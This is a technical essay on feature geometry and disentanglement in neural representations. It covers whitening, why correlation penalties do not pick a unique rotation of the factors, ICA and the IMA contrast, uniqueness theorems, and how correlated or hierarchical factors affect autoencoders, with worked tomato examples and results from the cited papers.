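Random directions are already so close to perpendicular that near-orthogonality is little evidence that a model's features mean anything. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which re-examines two papers on how language models represent concepts such as "animal" and "mammal". Those papers take the vectors that a model uses to score each possible next token, whiten them so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity, and then derive a vector for each concept. In the whitened space, the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", which looks like evidence that the model has organised the concepts into a hierarchy.

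Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on concepts that should not be orthogonal. Joy and sadness came out roughly orthogonal, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each a list of around a hundred unrelated objects, showed the same orthogonality as the animals. The animal categories also remained orthogonal when the researchers replaced the model's trained token vectors with random ones.

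The explanation is simplest in a space with at least as many dimensions as the model has tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy will fit. Golechha and colleagues take six tokens, a to f, and declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". Let the six whitened vectors be the coordinate axes, and let each category's vector be the average of its members:

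- blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)
- lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- lant minus blegg = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The inner product of the first and last vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, just as for "animal" and "mammal". (Golechha and colleagues add the members' vectors instead of averaging them. The inner product is then −2, so the example needs the average.)

Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, by the same reasoning as for batch noise. In the model studied, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.022, or about 1.3 degrees from a right angle. The cosines between concepts would have to be clearly smaller than this to count as evidence of structure.

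The experiments show that this test would find an animal hierarchy whether or not the model contained one, but they don't show that the hierarchy is absent. The same baseline applies to the fingerprint tokens. Random vectors in 128 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.09 in magnitude, so eight of them would come close to meeting the condition ⟨f′ᵢ, f′ⱼ⟩ ≈ 0 without any diversity loss.

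## Why uncorrelated features are not unique

Premise 5, that orthogonal features each capture one independent factor, is false. Rotating a set of uncorrelated features with variance 1 gives another such set, and a correlation penalty has the same value for both. The penalty therefore doesn't favour a set that matches the factors exactly over its rotations. Finding the right rotation requires a further assumption, either about how the factors are distributed or about how they affect the data.

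### Rotating uncorrelated units

Let z be a vector of n white units, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so their covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. A rotation multiplies z by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ = I. (This definition also admits reflections, which makes no difference here.) The covariance matrix of the rotated units is

Cov(Qz) = Q I Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I.

The rotated units are therefore also white. Rotations are the only linear maps that keep the units white, because if Wz is white then WWᵀ = I, which makes W a rotation.

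For n units, Q has n² entries. The equation QᵀQ = I is symmetric, so it places n(n + 1)/2 conditions on them. That leaves n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, which is one angle for two units, 28 parameters for eight and 2,016 for 64.

For example, let a be 1 for a red tomato and −1 for a green one, and let b be 1 for a large tomato and −1 for a small one. Suppose all four kinds are equally common, so the factors a and b are independent. The units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 each have variance 1. They are uncorrelated but dependent, like the sums and differences in the section on total correlation. The first unit is 1.41 for large red tomatoes, −1.41 for small green ones and 0 for the rest. Its correlation with each factor is 0.71, so "red" describes it no better than "large" does.

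Larger layers can mix factors more thoroughly. If 64 units are a random rotation of 64 factors, the typical correlation between a unit and a factor is 1/√64, or 0.125. The factor most correlated with a unit usually accounts for only about a tenth of that unit's variance.

The main loss may not favour the right rotation either. If the next layer multiplies the units by a weight matrix V, replacing V with VQᵀ cancels the rotation, because VQᵀQz = Vz. The output stays the same, and so does the sum of the squared weights, which many training programs also penalise. Training can favour one rotation only if some part of the network acts on each unit separately, for example by setting negative values to zero.

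Statisticians face the same choice when they whiten data. Kessy and colleagues write every whitening matrix as QΣ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and compare five standard ways to choose Q. Three of these give different results when the inputs are a tomato's redness and size, each scaled to variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. The table shows the correlation of each whitened unit with each input.

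| Method | Unit 1 with redness | Unit 1 with size | Unit 2 with redness | Unit 2 with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric matrix | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Triangular matrix (Cholesky) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |

The correlation penalty P is zero for all three. Kessy and colleagues recommend symmetric whitening to keep each unit close to one input, and principal component analysis to pack as much of the inputs as possible into the first few units. (They prefer versions that first scale the inputs to variance 1, as here.) The choice between them depends on what the user wants to do with the units, since both make the correlation zero.

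### The objection from Proposition 3.5

This objection draws on the medical paper by Li and colleagues, who use Proposition 3.5 to explain why disentangled tokens are useful. When a diagnosis depends on only s of k factors and each token tracks one factor, a classifier has to find the s relevant tokens, and the number of labelled recordings it needs grows in proportion to s log k. If the tokens are entangled, the number grows in proportion to k. In the proof, the entangled tokens are F′ = Uz\*, where z\* holds the true factors and U is a rotation that mixes all of them.

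The diversity loss has the same value in both cases. Let the columns of F\* be tokens that each track one factor, and let F′ = F\*Uᵀ be the tokens after U has mixed them. Then

det(I + cF′ᵀF′) = det(U(I + cF\*ᵀF\*)Uᵀ) = det(I + cF\*ᵀF\*).

This holds for every rotation and every recording. (If U mixes the coordinates within each token instead, F′ᵀF′ doesn't change.) The "fixed energy constraint" doesn't rule out the rotated tokens, because perpendicular tokens of equal length stay perpendicular and equally long after a rotation. The optimum in Lemma 3.2 therefore includes both the disentangled tokens and the entangled ones that Proposition 3.5 compares them with.

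Li and colleagues end the proof by saying that "enforcing disentanglement" makes the diagnosis easier to learn. The proposition supports this for a method that produces disentangled tokens, but their loss doesn't enforce disentanglement as the proposition defines it. The benefit may also be small with so few tokens. If two of eight factors matter, the proof's measure of complexity is 9 for entangled tokens and about 4.8 for disentangled ones, ignoring an unspecified constant. They also prove that perpendicular tokens protect against noise, but this protection is the same for every rotation.

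The tokens could still specialise for other reasons. The encoder produces each token with a separate learned query, and some mixtures may be harder for the decoder to use than others. Any specialisation would then come from the architecture and the reconstruction loss, which the proofs about determinants don't cover.

### Uncorrelated units in an autoencoder with known factors

Oriou, Krah and Koellermeier (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimating Autoencoder (IDEA) Using CancelOut Layer and a Projected Loss*, tested a correlation penalty on data with known factors. They generated 20,000 artificial profiles, each giving the speed of flowing water at 100 heights. In the largest of three tests, each profile was a fixed curve plus a weighted sum of four other curves. The true factors are the four weights, which they drew independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

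Their loss includes the sum of the squared entries of R − I, which equals P, with a weight of 0.001. They expected this term to provide "a more interpretable set of features". The autoencoder started with eight units, and a separate mechanism switched off those it didn't need, correctly leaving four.

After training, the four units were completely uncorrelated, but they combined the true weights in a way that Oriou and colleagues found hard to trace back. One unit had almost no correlation with any of the weights. It was still useful, because the best version with only three units had a reconstruction error more than 100 times as high.

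A rotation alone can't explain that unit. If the units were a rotation of the four weights (centred and scaled to variance 1), each unit's squared correlations with the weights would add up to 1. For this unit they add up to almost 0, so it must depend on the weights nonlinearly, as x² − 1 depends on x.

The results were easier to interpret in a simulation of a more realistic flow. Oriou and colleagues added a loss term that trained the first unit to match the height of the water, and the two were perfectly correlated. Of the other two units, one matched a known coefficient except for its sign, and the other combined two coefficients that were correlated in the data. So a unit can match a factor under the penalty, but only the first unit was trained to match a specific quantity.

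### Independent component analysis and the Gaussian dilemma

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the rotation by assuming that the factors are independent, not just uncorrelated. It models the data as x = As, where s holds the factors and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Whitening x gives the factors, scaled to variance 1 and then rotated. ICA then searches for the rotation that makes the units independent. Gresele and colleagues explain that this determines the factors up to order and scale if at most one factor is Gaussian.

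Fourth powers show how the data can reveal the rotation. Let a and b be independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a unit compute a cos θ + b sin θ. Its average fourth power is

E[a⁴] cos⁴ θ + E[b⁴] sin⁴ θ + 6 cos² θ sin² θ.

If both factors are always 1 or −1, the average fourth power of a unit simplifies to 1 + sin² 2θ. This ranges from 1, when the unit tracks a single factor, to 2, when it mixes both equally. A program could recover redness and size from the mixed tomato units by rotating them until their average fourth power is as small as possible. For two Gaussian factors, however, the average is 3 at every angle.

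In Comon's decomposition of total correlation, rotating white units changes only their individual negentropies, so total correlation is lowest when the individual units are as far from Gaussian as possible. P is zero for every rotation, so minimising it does not select one.

Zero correlation is not enough to identify separate factors, whether or not the factors are Gaussian. If the units are jointly Gaussian, zero correlation implies independence. But the probability density of white Gaussian units depends only on the length of the vector z, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so every rotation fits the data equally well, however much data there is. If the factors are not Gaussian, the data can determine the rotation, but only through quantities such as fourth powers, which a correlation penalty does not include.

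Zero correlation therefore fails to identify the factors in either case. In premises 1 and 2, Li and colleagues assume Gaussian tokens to connect their loss to total correlation. Under that assumption, independence cannot single out the true factors, which premise 5 requires it to do.

Further assumptions can make the features unique. For example, principal component analysis recovers Gaussian factors if they have different variances and affect the data along perpendicular directions. But the correlation penalty imposes neither condition.

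### Sparsity and non-negativity

A factor is sparse if it is zero on most inputs. Sparse autoencoders rely on factors being sparse, and many penalise the average absolute activation. The table shows how this average and the average fourth power change when a unit mixes two independent factors equally. All factors have mean 0 and variance 1, and the sparse ones are nonzero on 1% of inputs.

| Factors | Fourth power, one factor | Fourth power, equal mixture | Absolute value, one factor | Absolute value, equal mixture |
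|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 or −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sparse | 100 | 51.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

If the factors are sparse, mixing them raises the average absolute activation by about 40%, because an input with one active factor now activates two units. Minimising this average therefore separates the factors. But if the factors are always 1 or −1, mixing lowers the average, so minimising it mixes them as thoroughly as possible. If they are Gaussian, mixing leaves the average unchanged. A sparsity penalty can thus determine the rotation, but it gives the right one only if the factors are sparse.

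Another option is to forbid negative activations and penalise the average squared activation, which in a brain would correspond to energy use. Each unit then needs an offset that raises its lowest value to zero. For the tomato factors, the total penalty is lower when each factor has its own unit. The units a + 1 and b + 1 are always 0 or 2, so each has an average square of 2 and the total penalty is 4. The mixed units (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 can each fall to −1.41, so they need larger offsets and their total penalty is 6.

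This depends on which combinations of values occur. Suppose instead that one factor is always 0 while the other is 1 or −1, with the four possible cases equally common. The factors are still uncorrelated, but the separate units now have a total energy of 3 and the mixed ones only 2, because the two factors never take extreme values together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell and colleagues, 2024) gives the general theory for linear autoencoders with non-negative, energy-efficient units. The units separate the factors if the combinations of values that occur are spread widely enough, even if the factors aren't independent.

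### Why independence fails for nonlinear mixing

The guarantee for ICA requires linear mixing. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that when the mixing is nonlinear, units can be independent and still mix the factors. Gresele and colleagues describe two ways to construct such units.

The first, the Darmois construction, works for almost any continuous data. For two observed variables, it defines two units:

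- Unit 1 is the proportion of inputs on which the first variable is lower than on the current input.
- Unit 2 is the same proportion for the second variable, counted only among inputs with the same value of the first.

Both units are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Unit 2 has this distribution for every value of unit 1, so the two are independent. But unit 1 is only a rescaled copy of the first variable. If that variable is a pixel's brightness, and the brightness depends on every factor, unit 1 depends on every factor too. Taking the variables in the opposite order gives a different pair of independent units.

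The other construction mixes the true factors without changing their distribution. Suppose two independent factors are each uniform between 0 and 1.

1. Stretch each factor separately so that its distribution becomes a standard Gaussian. The values 0.9 and 0.5 become 1.28 and 0.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, taking the sum and the difference divided by √2. Both values are now 0.91.
3. Reverse the stretching. Both values become 0.82.

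The results are again independent and uniform, because the rotation in step 2 keeps the Gaussian variables independent and standard. But each unit now depends on both factors. For instance, if the original values are 0.5 and 0.9, the first unit is still 0.82 and only the second changes, to 0.18.

In linear ICA, the rotation can be identified if the factors are non-Gaussian. This doesn't hold for nonlinear networks, because a network can make each factor Gaussian, rotate them and then restore the original distributions. The resulting features are still independent, but each can mix several of the original factors.

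There are two main ways to restore uniqueness. One is to use more information, such as time stamps, class labels or a second noisy view of each input. The other is to restrict how the factors may affect the data. Gresele and colleagues cite results that use the first approach, but they take the second.

### Hadamard's inequality applied to a decoder

Let a decoder f compute the data from the factors. Column i of its Jacobian J, written Jᵢ, lists how much each data value changes per unit of a very small increase in factor i. Gresele and colleagues apply Hadamard's inequality to these columns to obtain a penalty, the independent mechanism analysis (IMA) contrast:

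c = Σ log ‖Jᵢ‖ − log |det J|.

For an invertible decoder, the contrast is zero only if all the columns are perpendicular, which means that different factors change the data in perpendicular directions. Gresele and colleagues motivate this with the example of microphones recording several people at a party. They assume that the speakers' positions, which determine how each voice reaches the microphones, are not fine-tuned to one another. With many microphones, independently chosen directions of influence would then be nearly perpendicular.

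The contrast can detect a rotation that the correlation penalty misses. Suppose the columns are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The product of their lengths and the determinant are both 2, so the contrast is 0. After a 45-degree rotation of the factors, the columns become (1.41, 0.71) and (1.41, −0.71). The determinant is still 2, but the product of the lengths is 2.5, so the contrast rises to log 1.25, or 0.22. Reordering the factors or rescaling each one separately leaves the contrast at zero. But if both columns had the same length, they would stay perpendicular after any rotation, so the contrast would stay at zero and couldn't be used to distinguish between rotations.

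Perpendicular columns alone don't determine the factors. Two Cartesian coordinates can describe a ball's position on a rectangular field, but so can its distance and angle from the centre. Increasing the distance moves the ball outwards and changing the angle moves it at right angles to that, so both descriptions have a contrast of zero.

Assuming independence can determine which pair of coordinates to choose. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, the Cartesian coordinates are independent but distance and angle are not. If its position instead follows a round Gaussian distribution around the centre, both pairs are independent, so the assumption doesn't favour either. Gresele and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast can't identify the factors in this Gaussian case.

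Gresele and colleagues assume independent factors, a smooth invertible decoder with as many outputs as factors, and a contrast of zero for the true decoder. They prove that the Darmois construction then always has a positive contrast if at least two of the observed variables depend on each other. They prove the same for the rotated-Gaussian construction, but only if the decoder preserves angles and the rotation does more than reorder the non-Gaussian factors. Under these conditions, the results rule out two known families of false solutions, but not all others. They state that they have no full identifiability result.

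The researchers tested 1,000 random mixtures of two factors, and every Darmois solution they trained had a contrast clearly above zero. They also trained normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that compute an exact probability density for each input, on mixtures of five or seven factors. The flows recovered the true factors better when the contrast was added to the loss. But the decoders that generated these data were designed to have perpendicular columns. When the researchers mixed the factors with ordinary neural networks instead, the contrast of the true solution rose with the number of layers, though it typically stayed below that of the Darmois solution.

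### Stable features in entropy-ordered flows

Galperin and Köthe aim for features that are the same each time they train the network, whether or not these match the factors that generated the data. Their entropy-ordered flows are normalizing flows with as many units as each data point has values and a standard Gaussian distribution for the units. Rotation leaves this distribution unchanged, so the likelihood alone can't determine which rotation to use. To choose one, they add the contrast to the loss with a weight λ. After training, they order the units by entropy, which measures how much the data vary along each unit's coordinate lines.

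The researchers prove that the optimum for a linear decoder is principal component analysis. They do not prove uniqueness for nonlinear decoders, although they expect only the sign of each unit to remain undetermined. In the linear case at least, two components with equal variance can also be rotated without changing the likelihood or the contrast. This matters for photographs because the researchers add noise of equal strength in every direction, and many units carry little besides that noise.

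Their main test used small photographs of faces, each with 2,352 values. They compared the directions in which each unit changes the image in separately trained networks. They counted a unit as stable if the average squared cosine between its directions in two networks was at least 0.5. The table gives the average number of stable units per pair of networks.

| Method | Stable units |
|---|---|
| Flow without the contrast | 0 |
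| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.01 | 4 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 25 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 121 |
| FactorVAE, the best autoencoder (32 units) | 16 |

With longer training, the number for λ = 1 rose to 154. The network also had to be able to rotate its units. Galperin and Köthe gave it twelve matrices for mixing units, and in shorter runs it had 47 stable units when they trained all twelve, nine when they trained only the last and three when they trained none. The network still found features such as the direction of gaze when the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, so these features don't depend on a built-in notion of neighbouring pixels.

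The contrast therefore makes many more features reproducible, but a reproducible feature can still mix several factors. Principal component analysis would return the sum and the difference of redness and size every time. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with known factors, the flow with λ = 1 scored only 0.07 on DCI disentanglement, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far each unit tracks a single factor.

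### A uniqueness theorem and its assumptions

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that the factors are unique up to their order and a separate rescaling of each, which may be nonlinear. They don't require the factors to be independent. Besides perpendicular Jacobian columns, their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decoder is invertible and real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series.
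- Every combination of factor values is possible. More exactly, the possible combinations fill a hypercube after a separate stretching of each factor.
- Factors have no purely joint effect on how one decoder's perpendicular directions are rotated relative to another's.

The second assumption selects the Cartesian coordinates of the ball on a rectangular field because any horizontal position can occur with any vertical one. The greatest distances from the centre, however, occur only towards the corners.

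The proof compares two decoders that fit the same data.

1. The map from one set of factors to the other has a Jacobian of the form D₁RD₂, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and R is a rotation that can vary from point to point.
2. After stretching, this map takes the hypercube to itself, with faces going to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, R can only reorder the factors and flip their signs. It varies smoothly, so it is constant there.
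3. Edges leave each corner in the direction of every factor, so all derivatives of R with respect to a single factor are zero at the corner.
4. By the assumption about joint effects, the mixed derivatives are zero there too. A real-analytic function with no nonzero derivatives at a point is constant, so R is the same everywhere.
5. One set of factors is therefore a reordered and separately stretched version of the other.

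The assumption about joint effects is essential. Suppose the true factors x and y fill a square, with values between 0 and 1, and the decoder simply copies them. Define a new factor

v = y + 0.1 sin(πy) cos(πx),

and let u be constant along the curves that cross the level lines of v at right angles. With suitable labels for those curves, u and v also fill a square, and a decoder that computes x and y from them has perpendicular Jacobian columns everywhere. Yet v depends on both x and y. The mixing is mild, since v differs from y by at most 0.1, but it shows that perpendicular columns and a full range of combinations don't guarantee uniqueness. Only the assumption about joint effects excludes this pair. Simon and colleagues treat perpendicular influence as part of what makes a factor meaningful, not as something to verify in each dataset.

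They also prove a version for independent factors, which can be unbounded. It requires that at most one factor is Gaussian, as in linear ICA, and that the decoder behaves regularly at the extremes.

Their main test used 720 flows trained on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Flows trained without the contrast consistently failed to recover the factors. Adding it often gave almost perfect recovery, with similar results for independent and dependent factors. But here too the true decoders were built to have perpendicular columns, and the contrast doesn't enforce the assumption about joint effects. The test shows that the method works on suitable data, but it doesn't show how often real data are suitable.

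A second experiment separated independence from perpendicular influence in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each input as a small cloud of points. A standard VAE uses Gaussian clouds aligned with the units' axes, and earlier work showed that this alignment favours perpendicular Jacobian columns. Simon and colleagues used more flexible clouds while still pushing the units towards independence. Averaged over ten runs, the DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of images of coloured objects. The flexible clouds may have affected training in other ways, so the drop may not be due only to the change in perpendicular influence. But it supports the mathematical result that pushing units towards independence isn't enough to separate the factors.

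## When the true features are correlated

If the true factors are uncorrelated, a correlation penalty allows units that track them, though it doesn't favour those units over their rotations. But real factors are often correlated; larger tomatoes may tend to be redder, for example. Units that track such factors exactly are correlated too, so the penalty favours other units.

### Two related on/off factors

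Let a be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a green one, and let b be 1 for a large tomato and 0 for a small one. Each is 1 on half of the photographs, and both are 1 on 37.5% of them, compared with 25% if they were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125. Each variance is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.5. Two units equal to a and b track one factor each perfectly, but their penalty P is 0.5. The table compares them with two alternatives with zero penalty.

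| Tomato | Share | a | b | b − a/2 | a, whitened | b, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, large | 37.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Red, small | 12.5% | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Green, large | 12.5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| Green, small | 37.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 |

One alternative is to keep a and replace b with b − a/2. The new unit's activation is 1 for large green tomatoes, 0.5 for large red ones, 0 for small green ones and −0.5 for small red ones. A threshold of 0.25 still separates large tomatoes from small ones, but the activation also depends on colour, so no plain description such as "large" predicts it. The colour can also be worked out from the activation, since all four values differ.

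The other alternative, symmetric whitening, changes both units a little. A correlation of 0.5 means that the centred activation vectors of a and b are 60 degrees apart. Symmetric whitening turns each vector outwards by 15 degrees to make them perpendicular. Each new unit keeps a correlation of cos 15° = 0.966 with its own factor, and its correlation with the other factor falls from 0.5 to 0.26. The sign of each unit still gives the right colour or size, but its strength is distorted, so the "red" unit is higher for small red tomatoes than for large ones.

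For two factors with a correlation of 0.5, then, zero correlation needn't do much damage, although the penalty doesn't favour the milder alternative.

### When decorrelation and fidelity conflict

The damage grows with the strength of the correlations and the number of factors. If n factors all have the same correlation r with one another, symmetric whitening leaves each unit with a correlation to its own factor of

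[√(1 + (n − 1)r) + (n − 1)√(1 − r)] / n.

| Correlation between factors | 2 factors | 10 factors | 100 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

No other way of removing the correlations gives the least well-preserved factor a higher correlation with its unit. This follows from a result in *CORAL* (Fulton, Fulton and colleagues, 2026), a method for decorrelating variables while keeping each one recognisable. *CORAL* defines a threshold, the highest correlation that every decorrelated unit can keep with its own original variable at the same time. Above that threshold, some correlation between units has to remain. The paper proves that the threshold lies between the smallest and the average diagonal entry of R^(1/2), the symmetric square root of the correlation matrix. When the correlations are all equal, the diagonal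 entries are too, so the two bounds coincide and the table gives the threshold exactly.

Fulton and colleagues estimated the threshold for simulated and real data. The table shows the lowest correlation between any variable and its own unit after complete decorrelation.

| Data | Principal component analysis | Symmetric whitening | Best solution found | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated variables | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.949 | 0.950 |
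| 8 development indicators, 137 countries | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| 13 measurements of 178 wines | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.826 | 0.835 |

Fulton and colleagues conclude that decorrelation need not destroy a variable's identity. That is reasonable for the simulated variables, whose correlations average only 0.07 in absolute value. The country data are a harder case because indicators such as fertility, life expectancy and child mortality are closely related. A unit that correlates at 0.75 with its indicator shares little more than half its variance with it. When Fulton and colleagues required every unit to correlate with its indicator at 0.95 or higher, two of the units had a correlation of 0.66 with each other.

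*CORAL* also starts from a list of the variables to preserve, which a network trained with a correlation penalty doesn't have.

Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026), in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, prove a similar trade-off for units that researchers align with known labels. The units match their labels best when their correlations are unrestricted, less well when they must be uncorrelated with each other, and worst when each must be uncorrelated with every label except its own. In the tomato example, the correlation between each unit and its own label is 1, 0.966 and 0.866 in these three cases. In the third case, the units also have a correlation of −0.5 with each other.

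Which of these is best depends on the disentanglement score used. In simulations by Łazęcka and Szczurek, forcing the units to be uncorrelated lowered the DCI disentanglement score but raised another score, which measures the gap between the best and second-best units for predicting a label. In the tomato example, whitening widens this gap from 75 points to 87, even though neither whitened unit tracks redness exactly. The exact units explain 100% and 25% of the variance in redness, while the whitened units explain 93% and 7%.

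### What enforcing independence discards

Labels don't solve the problem if training still forces the units to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows this using two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8. A linear model receives a noisy measurement of each factor and must predict each factor from a separate unit. The table gives the share of the factors' variance that the predictions explain when the factors are correlated as in training, and when they are uncorrelated.

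| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Prediction with independent units | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Prediction with conditionally independent units | 90.9% | 90.9% |

When trained only to predict, the model uses each measurement to correct the noise in the other, which makes its predictions worse when the correlation disappears. Requiring independence gives worse results on data both with and without the correlation. Because all the variables here are Gaussian, independence is equivalent to zero correlation, and the best independent solution is a rescaled symmetric whitening of the two measurements. This model therefore loses at least 22 percentage points on the training distribution if its units are uncorrelated.

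Funke and colleagues also prove more generally that if two factors are dependent and the units are independent, at least one unit must lack some information about its factor. Otherwise each unit would determine its factor, and independent units would make the factors independent too. The result requires full independence, however. The units a and b − a/2 are uncorrelated, yet each determines its own factor. A correlation penalty may therefore preserve the information but put it in a form that is harder to describe.

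Their alternative is conditional independence, which requires the units to be independent only among inputs that share the same value of one factor, for each factor in turn. A unit equal to a is constant among red tomatoes and among green ones, so within each group it is independent of the other unit. The same holds for a unit equal to b among large tomatoes and among small ones. The exact units therefore satisfy the condition, even though the correlation penalty rejects them. The uncorrelated pair a and b − a/2 fails it, because among large tomatoes the second unit is 0.5 if the tomato is red and 1 if it is green, so it depends on the first.

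Funke and colleagues tested conditional independence on photographs of faces, chosen so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. A network trained only to predict the two labels failed on 49% of the rare unsmiling men, compared with 25% when conditional independence was added to the training. But the method needs labels with a limited set of values, and someone has to decide in advance which correlations the network shouldn't rely on.

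The labels can also be too coarse. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a "walking" label that covers both strolls and brisk walks, when some people rarely walk briskly. Pace is then correlated with the person even among inputs labelled "walking", so conditioning on that label still pushes the network to discard information about pace. That information matters because brisk walking is easily confused with running. Hu and Chen therefore look for clusters within each label and condition on those instead. On seven datasets, their method's accuracy was on average 7.8% higher than the best competing method's. They also prove that the problem can return if a cluster contains several types of walk.

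### Autoencoders trained on correlated factors

Autoencoders trained without labels tend to mix correlated factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models, mostly on images in which they had correlated two factors. Their main comparison covered six types of variational autoencoder that all favour independent units, two of them by penalising covariances directly.

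In one dataset, an object's size was correlated with the angle of view. When the correlation was strong, two units typically each mixed both factors. One followed their common trend and the other followed departures from it, much like the sum and difference that principal component analysis would return. Higher scores in the table mean that the units mixed the factors more.

| Correlation between size and angle | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
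|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller in two other datasets, where the score for the correlated pair rose from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

Träuble and colleagues attribute the mixing to the assumption that the units are independent. If one unit tracked size and another tracked angle, a model with independent units would generate every combination of the two, including ones that rarely occur in the data. They prove that, when the maps between factors and units are smooth and invertible, such a model can match the data exactly only if its units mix the factors. All six methods assume independent units, so the experiment doesn't show how much the added penalties contribute.

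The mixing was easy to undo with a little outside information. A linear regression on 100 labelled images lowered the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often gave a perfect DCI score, even with strong correlations.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) proposes another remedy, which replaces independence with the weaker requirement that every combination of two units' values be possible. For example, cows usually stand on grass, but they can stand on sand. For each pair of units, the program lists all combinations of the values in a batch, finds the one furthest from any real input, and uses that distance as the penalty.

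The distance is 0 for the exact tomato units because all four combinations of their values occur. It is 0.5 for the units a and b − a/2. For instance, the combination (1, 1) never occurs, and the nearest one that does is (1, 0.5). Across more than 20,000 models, Roth and colleagues report DCI scores up to 61% higher than those of standard methods.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the independence penalty and instead trains a network so that combining parts of different images produces valid images. On images of coloured objects, its DCI score, which measures disentanglement, was 0.84 when the factors were independent and about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of factors were correlated, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs. Good disentanglement on these images therefore doesn't require an independence penalty.

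### Parent and child concepts

Some concepts in language are related by definition. Every dog is an animal, so a unit for "dog" should fire only when a unit for "animal" does. If the animal unit fires on 10% of inputs and the dog unit on 2%, their correlation is 0.43, even though neither unit is redundant. This case also fails to meet the requirement of Roth and colleagues, because "dog without animal" is impossible.

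Features with correlated activations can still have perpendicular directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes conditional orthogonality, in which concepts from different levels of a hierarchy have perpendicular directions, while those from the same level may have overlapping ones. For example, "animal" and "dog" would have perpendicular directions, but "dog" and "cat" could have similar ones.

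The paper adapts this definition from the work on animal hierarchies that Golechha and colleagues re-examined. Given their results with nonsense categories, perpendicular levels are weak evidence of a learned hierarchy, but assuming that levels are perpendicular may still be useful when designing a sparse autoencoder.

Most sparse autoencoders compute all their activations in one step, which causes trouble when directions overlap. Suppose two concepts have the writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and an input contains only the first. If the units read along the same directions, their inner products with the input are 1 and 0.6, so both appear to be present. *From Flat to Hierarchical* instead uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that finds concepts one at a time:

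1. Choose the direction that has the largest inner product with the input.
2. Subtract that direction, multiplied by the inner product, from the input.
3. Repeat with whatever is left.

In the example, the algorithm chooses the first direction, which accounts for the whole input, so the second unit stays at zero. But the activations aren't exact when both concepts are present. For an input equal to twice the first direction plus the second, two steps give activations of 2.6 and 0.64 instead of 2 and 1.

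*From Flat to Hierarchical* proves that what is left after each step is perpendicular to the direction just chosen. But the next direction need not be perpendicular to that one, and in the example their cosine is 0.6. The algorithm therefore encourages conditional orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.

An artificial test used 20 concepts: 11 parents and nine children of three of those parents. Two standard sparse autoencoders pulled the children's directions towards their parents'. A "matryoshka" version, which trains nested groups of units to reconstruct the input on their own, kept the two levels apart but made siblings' directions too dissimilar. Matching pursuit recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity between siblings, but did worse on both when siblings' directions were too similar. The paper presents matching pursuit as a way to test assumptions about structure,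 not as a generally better autoencoder.

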